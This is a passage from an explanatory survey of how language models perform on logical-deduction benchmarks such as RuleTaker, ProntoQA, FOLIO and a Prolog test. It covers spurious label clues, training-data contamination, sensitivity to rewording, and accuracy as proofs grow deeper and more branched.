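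Each copy of the model did almost perfectly on new problems from its own generator and much worse on problems from the other. The copy trained on Label-Priority problems got 66.9% of the other generator's one-step problems right. Its accuracy fell to 53.0% at depth 2 but rose to 69.2% at depth 6, so proof length can't have caused the errors.

Training on both collections together didn't solve the problem. The model trained this way scored at least 95.6% at every depth on a mixed test. But when Zhang and colleagues tested it on examples from a slightly changed Label-Priority method, in which statements tended to have more alternative proofs, its accuracy at depth 6 was 55.2%.

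Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT with n layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem needing at most n − 2 steps, by constructing parameters that do so. The first layer sorts the text into facts, rules and the statement to judge. The middle layers repeatedly apply every rule whose conditions hold, much as RuleTaker's generator does, and the last layer checks whether the statement is among the results. The researchers built this model with BERT's usual 12 layers, and it solved every problem up to depth 10.

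The theorem shows that a correct solution exists, but not that training on examples will find it. In the experiment, training found settings that worked on examples from one generator but failed on examples from another.

### What the number of rules reveals

Zhang and colleagues instead attribute BERT's success on problems from the generator that produced its training data to simple counts that predict the label. In a logic without "not", adding a rule never removes a conclusion and sometimes adds one, so a statement is more likely to be provable when a problem has more rules. Among Rule-Priority problems, 49.9% of the statements were true in those with 38 rules and 92.7% in those with 80.

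The number of facts is a similar clue. The average number of adjectives per sentence is another, since a rule with more conditions is less likely to apply. Clues are stronger in combination. In the Rule-Priority collection, 90.8% of the statements were true when a problem had 15 facts. The share rose to 97.5% if the sentences also averaged about 2.7 adjectives, and to 99.1% if there were also 58 rules.

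To test whether BERT used the number of rules, the researchers built a balanced set of problems in which about half the statements were true for each number of rules up to 80. A copy of BERT trained on ordinary Rule-Priority problems scored 95.5% on those at depth 6 but only 88.3% on the balanced ones, so it had been using the count. A copy trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on Label-Priority problems at depth 6, up from 57.3% for the ordinary copy. That is still far below its score on problems from the generator it was trained on, which suggests that other clues remained in the problems.

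Removing them all would take too many examples. Suppose a clue makes a share p of the statements true. To get a balanced collection as large as the original, the generator has to produce k times as many problems, where k(1 − p) = 1/2, so

k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

For the three combinations above, k is about 5.5, 20 and 56. Nobody can list every clue in advance either, because a clue can be any pattern in the text that happens to correlate with the label.

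Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason, but the evidence is weaker for the copy trained on Rule-Priority problems than for the other copy. The Rule-Priority copy correctly solved at least 96% of the other generator's problems at depths up to 3, so it may have learned to apply rules for a few steps and used clues beyond that.

Each theory in RuleTaker has about as many true questions as false ones, so the simplest of these clues, the number of rules in a theory, can't reveal the answer. But clues can also depend on the statement. If many rules conclude that someone is green, "Bob is green" is more likely to be provable than a statement that no rule concludes. RuleTaker weakens this clue by asking about conclusions of rules whose conditions fail, but probably doesn't remove it.

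Even carefully designed tests can contain clues to the answer. In *JustLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated questions with the answers true, false and uncertain, and aimed to keep outside knowledge from helping. In a later revision, they report that the statement in a true or false question always appears somewhere in the premises, possibly negated, while the statement in an uncertain question does not. A rule that uses this and one other regularity in the wording, without any deduction, gets 79.6% of the answers right, compared with an average of 73.0% for the people they tested and 65.6% for GPT-4o.

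Chen and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could answer from knowledge alone, by giving it questions from several benchmarks without their premises. It scored 40.0% on FOLIO and 37.0% on ProofWriter, where guessing gets 33.3%. They conclude that prior knowledge helps on FOLIO, but the evidence is weak. The score on ProofWriter was almost as high, although nobody could know whether a made-up person there is red, and always answering "True" would score 38.5% on FOLIO's test set. On LogiQA 2.0, an exam-based benchmark where guessing gets 25%, GPT-4 scored 52.1% without the premises, which is much stronger evidence of recall.

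### Why random theories are mostly easy

A model that does derive its answers may still have been given only easy problems. Richardson and Sabharwal measured how hard RuleTaker's questions are by converting them into satisfiability problems. A set of sentences is satisfiable if all of them can be true together. Premises imply a statement exactly when adding the statement's negation to them makes the set unsatisfiable. For example, "Alan is rough" and "all rough people are green" imply that Alan is green, because adding "Alan is not green" produces a contradiction.

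They gave the converted questions to Z3, a program that solves logic problems, and counted how often it had to try out a value and how often it reached a contradiction and had to go back. The median was zero for both counts. For most RuleTaker questions, the solver only had to follow the rules forward.

RuleTaker's English can express much harder problems, such as 3SAT. In 3SAT, each condition joins three statements or their negations with "or". The condition "not A, or not B, or C" means the same as the rule "if A and B, then C", and RuleTaker has templates for all such rules. 3SAT is NP-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. However, random generation rarely produces the difficult cases.

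The difficulty of a random 3SAT problem depends mostly on its ratio of conditions to variables (basic statements that can be true or false). Almost every problem is satisfiable when there are few conditions per variable, and almost none is when there are many. The hardest problems lie in between, where about half are satisfiable. Richardson and Sabharwal generated problems from this range and turned them into RuleTaker's kind of English. They allowed a variable to appear more than once in a condition, so "A or A or A" became a simple fact, such as "The lion is red". With five to seven variables, the new theories were about as large as the original ones.

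T5 and RoBERTa, both fine-tuned on ordinary questions, fell from nearly perfect scores to below 60% on these theories, where guessing gets 50%.

The training questions help explain the drop. They came from ProofWriter's open-world set, in which a statement counts as proved only if a chain of rules leads to it. Richardson and Sabharwal compared those labels with full logic and corrected the roughly 1% that differed. Following the rules forward therefore gives the right answer to almost every training question, so training on them does little to teach a model any other method. The hard theories often require assuming something, finding that it leads to a contradiction, and trying the alternative.

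Models can learn to solve many hard problems from suitable examples. After training on hard problems with 5 to 12 variables, T5 averaged 93.4% on new problems of the same sizes. Its accuracy on hard problems fell to 80.7% with 20 variables, 72.7% with 30 and 51.8% with 50. Because its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, T5 had not learned a method that works regardless of size.

The tasks someone wants a system to do may still typically involve easy theories. For example, applying a short list of rules about who may enter a building probably never requires backtracking after reaching a contradiction. A high RuleTaker score is better evidence that a system can apply such lists than that it can do deduction in general.

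### Moving a trained model to another benchmark

If fine-tuning teaches a general method of deduction, a model trained on one benchmark should have an advantage on another. Pirozelli and colleagues tested frozen RoBERTa models and found partial transfer between LogicNLI and RuleTaker. The table also includes FOLIO and SimpleLogic, again in percent.

| Fine-tuned on | FOLIO | LogicNLI | RuleTaker | SimpleLogic |
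|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 32.9 | 25.5 | 50.0 | 61.2 |
| LogicNLI | 36.6 | 68.0 | 69.4 | 62.1 |
| RuleTaker | 40.3 | 36.0 | 99.4 | 62.9 |
| SimpleLogic | 32.9 | 25.4 | 51.0 | 92.4 |

SimpleLogic requires only "if" and "and", which RuleTaker and LogicNLI also use. Yet fine-tuning on either dataset raised accuracy on SimpleLogic by less than two points, and fine-tuning on SimpleLogic gave no real advantage anywhere else. RoBERTa without logical fine-tuning scored 61.2% on SimpleLogic, compared with 50% for guessing. Pirozelli and colleagues suggest that some of its problems can be solved from shallow clues such as the number of premises.

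These figures probably understate transfer. SimpleLogic's questions average 467 words and RuleTaker's 100, so a model could know how to apply rules and still have trouble with the longer text. Freezing the model also prevents it from adapting to a new format. But length can't explain why a model that scores 92.4% on SimpleLogic's long questions does no better than guessing on RuleTaker's short ones.

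### New order, new wording

General models not fine-tuned on a benchmark can also depend on features that are logically irrelevant, such as the order of the premises. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) summarises earlier work which found that models do best when the premises appear in the order in which the proof uses them. Changing the order isn't always harmful, though. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reversing the premises made most models less likely to commit certain fallacies, and psychologists have found similar effects in people.

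A test that rewords problems can still contain a clue to the answer. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses problems that give a chain of comparisons, such as which event came before which. An equivalent version of each problem shuffles the sentences and rewords some of them by swapping the names and changing "before" to "after". Originally, the reworded sentences in most problems all came from the end of the chain, so the wording revealed roughly where a sentence belonged. When the researchers spread the rewording evenly along the chain, GPT-5's accuracy on these problems fell from 90.5% to 82.8%.

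Accuracy on a single wording can hide such dependence. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, measure the chance that a model is either right on both of two wordings of a problem or wrong on both. If it answers a share θ of a problem's wordings correctly, that chance is

θ² + (1 − θ)²

averaged over all the problems. A model that is always right on four problems out of five and always wrong on the fifth has an accuracy of 80% and a consistency of 1. A model that gets four wordings out of five right on every problem has the same accuracy, but its consistency is 0.68. Srikanth and colleagues applied the measure to common-sense inference, but it works equally well for deduction.

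In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently language models answer logical problems, most of them from FOLIO and a few from LogicNLI. They changed each problem's formulas while preserving the logic, then had a language model turn them back into English. One example says that all social media applications have chat or video features and that TikTok is a social media application. The changed version may swap the two premises, replace the names and properties with letters, or add "or five times five equals one" to the conclusion. None of these changes affects the correct answer.

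In a second paper of the same name, Zhou, Fang and Zheng (2026) report results for six models on 3,091 pairs of problems, each made up of an original and a changed version. The share of pairs in which a model answered the two versions differently ranged from 20.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 29.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner, and was 26.8% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 got 73.3% of the original problems right, but got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. Averaged over the models, answers differed in 33.8% of pairs when the conclusion was changed, 33.1% after renaming, and 16.3% after changes to the set of premises, such as reordering, repeating or merging them.

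Some of these contradictions may not be model errors. The new English comes mostly from FOLIO's formulas, many of which are faulty, so a reworded problem may have a different answer from the original. Renaming is especially prone to this, because if a story's formulas use two names for one property, replacing only one of them breaks a connection that was clear in the original English. But Zhou and colleagues checked a sample of the reported contradictions and found few false reports.

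Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found that statements contrary to fact affected every method they tested, including those in which the model only translates the problem for a solver. Adding irrelevant text mainly affected the translation methods.

### Test questions in the training data

A model may also have seen the test during training. RuleTaker, ProofWriter, LogicNLI and most of FOLIO are public, and companies train general models on text collected from the web. If that text includes the questions and labels, a model can give the right label from memory without deriving it. Zhou and colleagues argue that testing pairs of equivalent problems reduces this risk, since remembering one version does not guarantee the same answer to the other. A large drop in accuracy after renaming could come from either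 memorisation or reliance on familiar words.

New questions are a more direct safeguard. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, used ProntoQA's generator to make 300 questions with one to three steps, set in false worlds and with distractors. Without further instructions, GPT-4, a 2023 model, got 83% right, mostly by writing only "True" or "False". In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.7% right under the same conditions, and all its correct answers included every fact and rule needed for the proof. This is good evidence of a derivation, although the check did not look for invalid steps elsewhere in the answer.

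New questions from a public generator still have familiar sentence patterns and invented words, so McGinness and Baumgartner also tried new names for the categories. The change did not affect Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it lowered the score of Falcon3 10B, a small model that only translated the questions for a solver. This suggests that Falcon3 had been relying partly on words it knew.

### How far prompting answers the objection

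The models in the SimpleLogic experiment learned their clues from hundreds of thousands of labeled examples. A general model that sees eight solved questions in a prompt can't work out from them that 92.7% of the statements in 80-rule problems are true. Its score is therefore much less likely to depend on quirks of the benchmark's generator, which is a good reason to trust it more than an equal score from a fine-tuned model.

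A prompted model can still use clues that need no training to notice. In JustLogic, for example, a model could reasonably guess "uncertain" whenever the premises never mention the statement. All the models that contradicted themselves in the LGMT tests were also prompted, so their answers still depended on wording even though they hadn't been trained on one generator's statistics.

Prompting also gives no protection if a company has already trained the model on the benchmark's patterns. Chen and colleagues point out that a new test set solves the problem of leaked questions, but that a developer could still train a model on unlimited examples from a public generator. That model would never have seen the test questions, but it would be in much the same position as BERT when it was tested on examples from the generator that produced its training data.

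## How recent models fare as proofs grow longer and more branched

In November 2026, Canoğlu and Qara published scores for five models on ProntoQA, ProofWriter, FOLIO and ProverQA. ProverQA, a benchmark by Qi and colleagues (2025), has English text written by a language model and labels from a theorem prover. Each model answered every question under two prompts, one asking only for the label and the other asking for a short chain of thought first. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of correct labels under the label-only prompt, then the percentage with a chain of thought.

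| Model | ProntoQA | ProofWriter | FOLIO | ProverQA, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100 / 99.5 | 89.8 / 87.1 | 84.6 / 82.4 | 71.0 / 71.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 100 / 100 | 96.4 / 96.0 | 79.1 / 76.4 | 59.0 / 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.0 / 98.0 | 53.3 / 72.9 | 67.0 / 76.9 | 49.0 / 59.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 / 100 | 83.6 / 85.3 | 84.1 / 85.2 | 71.9 / 63.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 / 100 | 92.9 / 93.8 | 85.2 / 83.5 | 76.2 / 71.9 |
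| Mean | 95.2 / 99.5 | 83.2 / 87.0 | 80.0 / 80.9 | 65.4 / 65.0 |

The two prompts mostly give similar results, probably because Canoğlu and Qara left the models' reasoning switched on, so the models reason before answering whatever the prompt asks for. At its default setting, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 22 points on ProntoQA when the prompt asked for steps, so it may do little reasoning at that setting.

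Arkoudas and Batzoglou distinguish two kinds of benchmark saturation. In ceiling saturation, the strongest two or three models score about 95% or more. In discriminative saturation, most models score above 90%, so the test is no longer useful for distinguishing between them. ProntoQA has reached both. Four of the five models answered all 200 questions correctly without writing any steps. Canoğlu and Qara use the benchmark only to check that their method doesn't hurt performance.

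ProofWriter still separates these models, but FOLIO does so only roughly. The chain-of-thought scores of DeepSeek, Grok and Qwen on FOLIO are within three points of each other, and with 182 questions, a score near 84% has a margin of error of about five points.

Even ProntoQA remains hard for weaker models. In *Logical Phase Transitions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B, an older model with seven billion parameters, scored 67.6% on 5-hop ProntoQA questions and 55.2% on depth-5 ProofWriter questions when prompted for a chain of thought. Neither paper tested RuleTaker or LogicNLI. DeepSeek R1, which scored about 75% on RuleTaker, dates from early 2025.

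### Which questions the scores cover

Two ProofWriter scores can come from quite different questions. *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes a common choice of 600 open-world ProofWriter questions at depth 5, 500 ProntoQA questions with five hops, and 204 FOLIO questions. Canoğlu and Qara used 45 ProofWriter questions at each depth from 1 to 5. For FOLIO, they used the validation set without the 22 questions that Olausson and colleagues had rejected.

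*Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) cleans FOLIO differently and tests Gemini 2.5 Flash with a chain of thought on 203 questions whose labels the researchers had checked. The model scored 73.9% overall but only 44.3% on conclusions labeled False. It is older than the five models in the table and answered a different set of questions, so comparing the scores doesn't measure progress precisely.

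Choosing questions by depth can also change the mix of answers. If "unknown" is the right answer more often at one depth than at another, a model that tends to answer "unknown" will score higher there, even if it is equally good at both kinds of deduction. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) balances the labels of the open-world ProofWriter questions so that guessing succeeds a third of the time at every depth.

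Testing models at greater depths also required new ProntoQA questions, because the original generator draws on only 17 category names and the released questions stop at four or five hops. The new questions go up to 64 hops.

### Changing depth or width alone

ProntoQA-OOD (Saparov, Pang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to vary the shape of proofs. It uses six rules of inference, including modus ponens, proof by cases and proof by contradiction, in which a reasoner assumes the opposite of a statement and derives something impossible. Depth and width each range from 2 to 5, where width is the number of statements that one step combines.

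Four models, all now long out of date, were given simple proofs in the prompt and tested on more complex ones. They could combine rules that the examples had shown separately, but they had difficulty with proofs longer than the examples. They could produce a case split or a proof by contradiction only if the prompt included an example of one.

*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the range to depth 20. Its program starts with a chain of 5, 10, 15 or 20 rules, then picks rules at random and adds either another condition with "and" or another alternative with "or". The width is the number of these additions. An extra condition doesn't need a derivation of its own, so width adds no joins, although an extra alternative can require a case split. The program also adds up to 20 distractors, and a language model turns the formulas into English about food, animals, universities or mathematics.

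Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 99.0% of the 2,880 questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort answered 97.4%. Neither model's accuracy changed much with depth or width. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 92.2% and lost 9 points from the smallest problems to the largest, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 80.0%. GPT-5.4 scored only 60.3% with its reasoning switched off. Distractors had little effect on the best two models, but adding 20 cut the accuracy of the older Qwen3-32B from 76.7% to 50.4%.

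A problem built on a chain of 20 rules may also have a shorter proof. Juran and colleagues checked several datasets for such shortcuts by finding the mandatory steps, meaning the rule applications that occur in every proof. They had no step-by-step model of ProverQA's logic, so they checked its premises instead. In 54% of the hard questions, but only 8% of the easy ones, fewer premises than the stated proof uses are enough to settle the answer. JustLogic, another 2025 benchmark that varies depth, has a different flaw, since a simple rule about wording scores higher on it than GPT-4o does.

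Juran and colleagues then built 600 problems with 1 to 20 mandatory steps, meaning that no shorter proof exists. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 407 problems whose premises prove or disprove the statement.

| Mandatory steps | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, low reasoning effort | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95 |
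| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 90 | 45 | 22 | 13 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning effort | 89 | 40 | 13 | 10 |

DeepSeek's perfect scores show that the problems are solvable as written, so the errors of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, come from the model rather than from flawed problems. Text length alone doesn't explain them, because among problems with fewer than 15 premises, the model's accuracy was 58% when the proof had at most seven mandatory steps and 17% when it had 13 or more.

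Xia, Atrey and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?*, varied the depth and width of formal proofs, which a program can check step by step. Their proofs use only "if ... then", two axioms and modus ponens. They fine-tuned two Llama models on 9,000 proofs with depths of 7, 10 and 13. The larger, eight-billion-parameter model wrote valid proofs for 98% of new problems at depth 7, 66% at depth 10 and 32% at depth 13. GPT-4o, given a few examples in the prompt, wrote valid proofs for 67%, 48% and 26% at the same depths.

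The Llama model had trained on all three depths, so its drop is not a failure to generalize to unseen depths. Long proofs remained harder, and a single wrong line invalidates a proof.

Xia and colleagues use "width" to mean the complexity of the formulas. At width 0 a formula might be "if P then Q", and at width 1 "if (if P then Q) then R". During training, they often replaced the letters in a proof with random formulas, which leaves the argument valid. This helped both models more with wide formulas than with deep proofs. Many of these proofs probably have joins, because modus ponens needs two formulas and both may come from earlier steps. Xia and colleagues didn't count the joins.

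*Logical Phase Transitions* instead uses a single difficulty score that adds the number of hops to the number of logical operators, weighted by type. Accuracy stayed fairly level over some ranges of the score and fell abruptly over others. This happened in small open-weight models as well as in GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.1, all now superseded. A higher score can mean more hops, more operators or both, so the score alone can't identify which caused a fall.

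### A Prolog test in which proofs have thousands of steps

Programs in the programming language Prolog consist of facts and rules, much like RuleTaker theories. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) wrote 2,400 questions about whether a program proves a statement, with depths from 0 to 22.

In one small example, an employee may use a computer system if they are approved for it and have completed training. Approval requires that the system is authorized and the employee is verified. Verification requires a background check, and a background check requires a confirmed identity. To show that Alice may use the human resources portal, a reasoner has to apply all four rules.

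The paper describes the proofs as simple chains because only one rule can establish each kind of conclusion, so the search has no choice points. But most rules in the larger programs have two or more conditions, and several of these may need their own derivations. The proofs therefore branch heavily through joins, and their size grows much faster than their depth. The median program has 95 rules at depth 10 and more than 2,400 at depth 22. Every rule is needed, so a depth-10 question takes about 95 rule applications, compared with five for a 5-hop ProntoQA question.

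Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight models, all released between February and April 2026. Most scored close to chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy up to depth 16, but it scored only 67% at depth 20, where guessing gets 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 kept pace with GPT-5.5 up to depth 12, but its accuracy fell sharply between depths 14 and 16.

Both this test and the one by Zheng and colleagues included Qwen3.5-27B. On the chains with up to 20 rules, it answered more than 90% of questions correctly. In the Prolog test, it was already reaching its output limit at depth 10. Depth 20 on the chains is therefore easier than depth 10 in the Prolog test, and the number of rule applications explains the difference better than depth does.

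Deeper Prolog questions also come with longer programs, so a model might fail because of the text's length rather than the depth of the question. To separate the two effects, Al-Negheimish and colleagues wrote 50 programs of maximum depth 10 and asked four open-weight models questions of every even depth about each one. The table shows the models' average accuracy in percent.

| Depth | Rules in the original program (median) | Accuracy, original programs | Accuracy, all programs about 2,600 tokens long |
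|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.1 | 85.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 99.1 | 83.3 |
| 4 | 9 | 97.8 | 77.3 |
| 6 | 23 | 89.5 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 51 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| 10 | 95 | 69.8 | 68.3 |

At depth 0, where the model only has to look up one fact, a longer text lowered its score by about 14 points. With the length fixed, going from depth 0 to depth 10 lowered it by another 17 points. Length and depth also had comparable effects in a statistical model of the results. However, the depth effect includes the effect of branching, because deeper questions in these programs also need more separate derivations.

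### Searching among branches

The Prolog questions have joins but no choice points. Rameshkumar and colleagues tested problems with choice points but no joins. Each problem starts from one fact to which several rules apply, but only one of those rules leads to the goal. In the paper's example, Fae is "inesam", and anyone inesam is both "appddi" and "imuack". Anyone imuack is "detmi", and the goal is to show that Fae is detmi. The right next step is to infer that Fae is imuack.

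The problems varied separately in the number of options at the start (2, 4, 8 or 16) and in the lookahead, which is the number of rounds of search needed to find the right option. Each problem came in two forms. One was a list of numbered points and arrows, for which the model had to write out a whole path to the goal. The other was in English and asked only for the next step.

The models were DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, with a few tests of o3. On an older collection of path problems with small lookaheads, R1 had scored 96% and o3-mini 99%. On the new path problems, every model's accuracy fell abruptly, mostly at lookaheads of 100 to 200, and earlier when there were more options. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, o3 solved 10% of the problems with two options and none of the problems with more.

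In English, accuracy collapsed sooner, at lookaheads between 10 and 64 for R1 and o3. It then stayed near 50% with two options and 25% with four, so the models were probably guessing. Problems that ask for a whole path are therefore the better test.

The researchers also made path problems up to 1,536 steps long with only one option at each step. These need no search, and the models followed much longer paths, but their accuracy still fell quickly on the longest. When the arrows appeared in the order of the path, all the models did almost perfectly, so their difficulty with the shuffled version was in finding the next arrow in a long list.

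### Lost premises, output limits, wrong steps and poor search

The most common error in these tests is to treat information in the text as missing. In every gpt-oss-120b error that Juran and colleagues traced by hand, the supposedly missing premise was in the text. In the Prolog test at depth 22, DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements, wrongly treating conditions that the program supported as unsupported. GPT-5.5 typically started its derivation correctly and then treated some fact as absent.

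The models also often answered "unprovable" correctly without identifying the missing fact. The researchers had made each unprovable question by altering one fact, so they knew which fact was missing. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 answered 84 of these questions correctly but identified the missing fact in only 34. DeepSeek V4 Pro identified it in 11% of its 91 correct answers. A test made up mostly of unprovable statements would have greatly overstated both models' ability.

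Rameshkumar and colleagues read R1's reasoning on 20 path problems for which it wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15 of them, R1 overlooked an arrow it needed along the way. In the other five, it noticed only one of the two options at the start, and its later steps were consistent but followed the wrong branch.

Output limits explain only some of the failures. Qwen3.5-27B and a smaller model from the same family ran out of tokens in the Prolog test, despite a limit of 82,000. But R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their limits, and their outputs tended to get shorter as the lookahead grew.

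GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged fewer than 20,000 output tokens at every depth of the Prolog test, well below their limit of 64,000. At depth 22 that is about eight tokens per rule, hardly enough to write out the proof. The models probably stopped short of a complete derivation even though they had tokens left. Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a larger limit might still raise accuracy.

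Individual steps are wrong less often on the benchmarks with short proofs. Canoğlu and Qara asked their five models for structured proofs and had a prover check each step. On the three benchmarks that allow "uncertain", 93% of the steps passed. The prover rejected 2.8% of steps that used modus ponens but more than a fifth of those that merged several inferences or paraphrased a premise. Some rejected steps may have been sound but mistranslated by the program that turned them into formulas.

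The models failed mainly by ending their proofs too soon. On ProverQA, they answered "uncertain" to 47.4% of the questions whose answer was true or false, though the steps they had written were mostly valid. These unfinished proofs were about half as long as the successful ones. The models gave the opposite answer, true for false or false for true, to at most 3.1% of such questions on any benchmark.

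Models make more wrong steps when a proof system gives them less freedom. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks in which models write proofs, check them, fill gaps in them or restore hidden parts. The problems fit on a few pages, so long texts and output limits can't explain the failures. On one of the easier proof-writing tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%. On a harder one, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini scored 6%. These five models date from 2025, and none of the 24 models tested solved the hardest tasks.

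The ProofGrid checker overlooks small slips in notation and finds the first real error in each proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude from this that the best models often plan a proof well but carry it out unreliably. Models also write steps that they reject when shown them in isolation, so they can evidently spot such errors but don't do so consistently while writing.

### How the same technology can prove open conjectures

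These failures seem hard to reconcile with what AI did in mathematics in 2026. OpenAI (October 2026), in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof was in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, within a day. In November, a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes, also passed Lean, as Sophie Huiberts (November 2026) describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

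Part of the explanation is that the models differ. The proofs came from newer systems than those in the Prolog test, whose strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from April 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both. The models tested on the path problems were older still, so the failures of R1 or GPT-4o are weak evidence of what AI can do now.

Rameshkumar and colleagues suggested in 2025 that their results had implications for real mathematics. They treated the number of lines in a written proof as comparable to lookahead. The models began to fail on the English problems at a lookahead of roughly 16, and about half the proofs in the collection they examined had more than 16 lines. By this reasoning, much of ordinary mathematics would have been beyond the models. The 2026 results show that the comparison is a poor guide to the limits of later systems.

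Models improved quickly at formal mathematics. *FormalProofBench* (March 2026) tests whether models can write machine-checked proofs at the level of a graduate course. The best of its 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded on 33.5% of the problems. GPT-5 Nano, which answers every ProntoQA question in the table correctly, succeeded on 12.5%. A model can therefore score perfectly on short chains of deduction and still fail most graduate problems, and a benchmark on which a small model scores 100% can't measure later improvement.

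A famous proof also doesn't show how often a model succeeds, which is what an accuracy score measures. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company gave one unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. According to Retraction Watch (October 2026), the resulting manuscripts contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 of them, or roughly 9%. That is an impressive result, because open problems are much harder than Prolog questions. But a mathematician needs only one correct proof of a conjecture and can ignore the failed attempts, which an accuracy score counts.

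A checker makes it possible to use attempts this way because it can reject a bad proof without a human reading it. It also helps with the weakness that Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe, since a model that plans well but makes careless errors can correct a step that Lean rejects. A long proof can also be built from many smaller results, which the model can cite by name once Lean has accepted them.

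The Prolog test offers none of this help. A model reads up to 62,000 tokens of facts and rules in random order and has to keep track of every one without error, but the task requires no new ideas. An ordinary Prolog interpreter answers even the largest question in about half a second, and a model with access to one could run the program.
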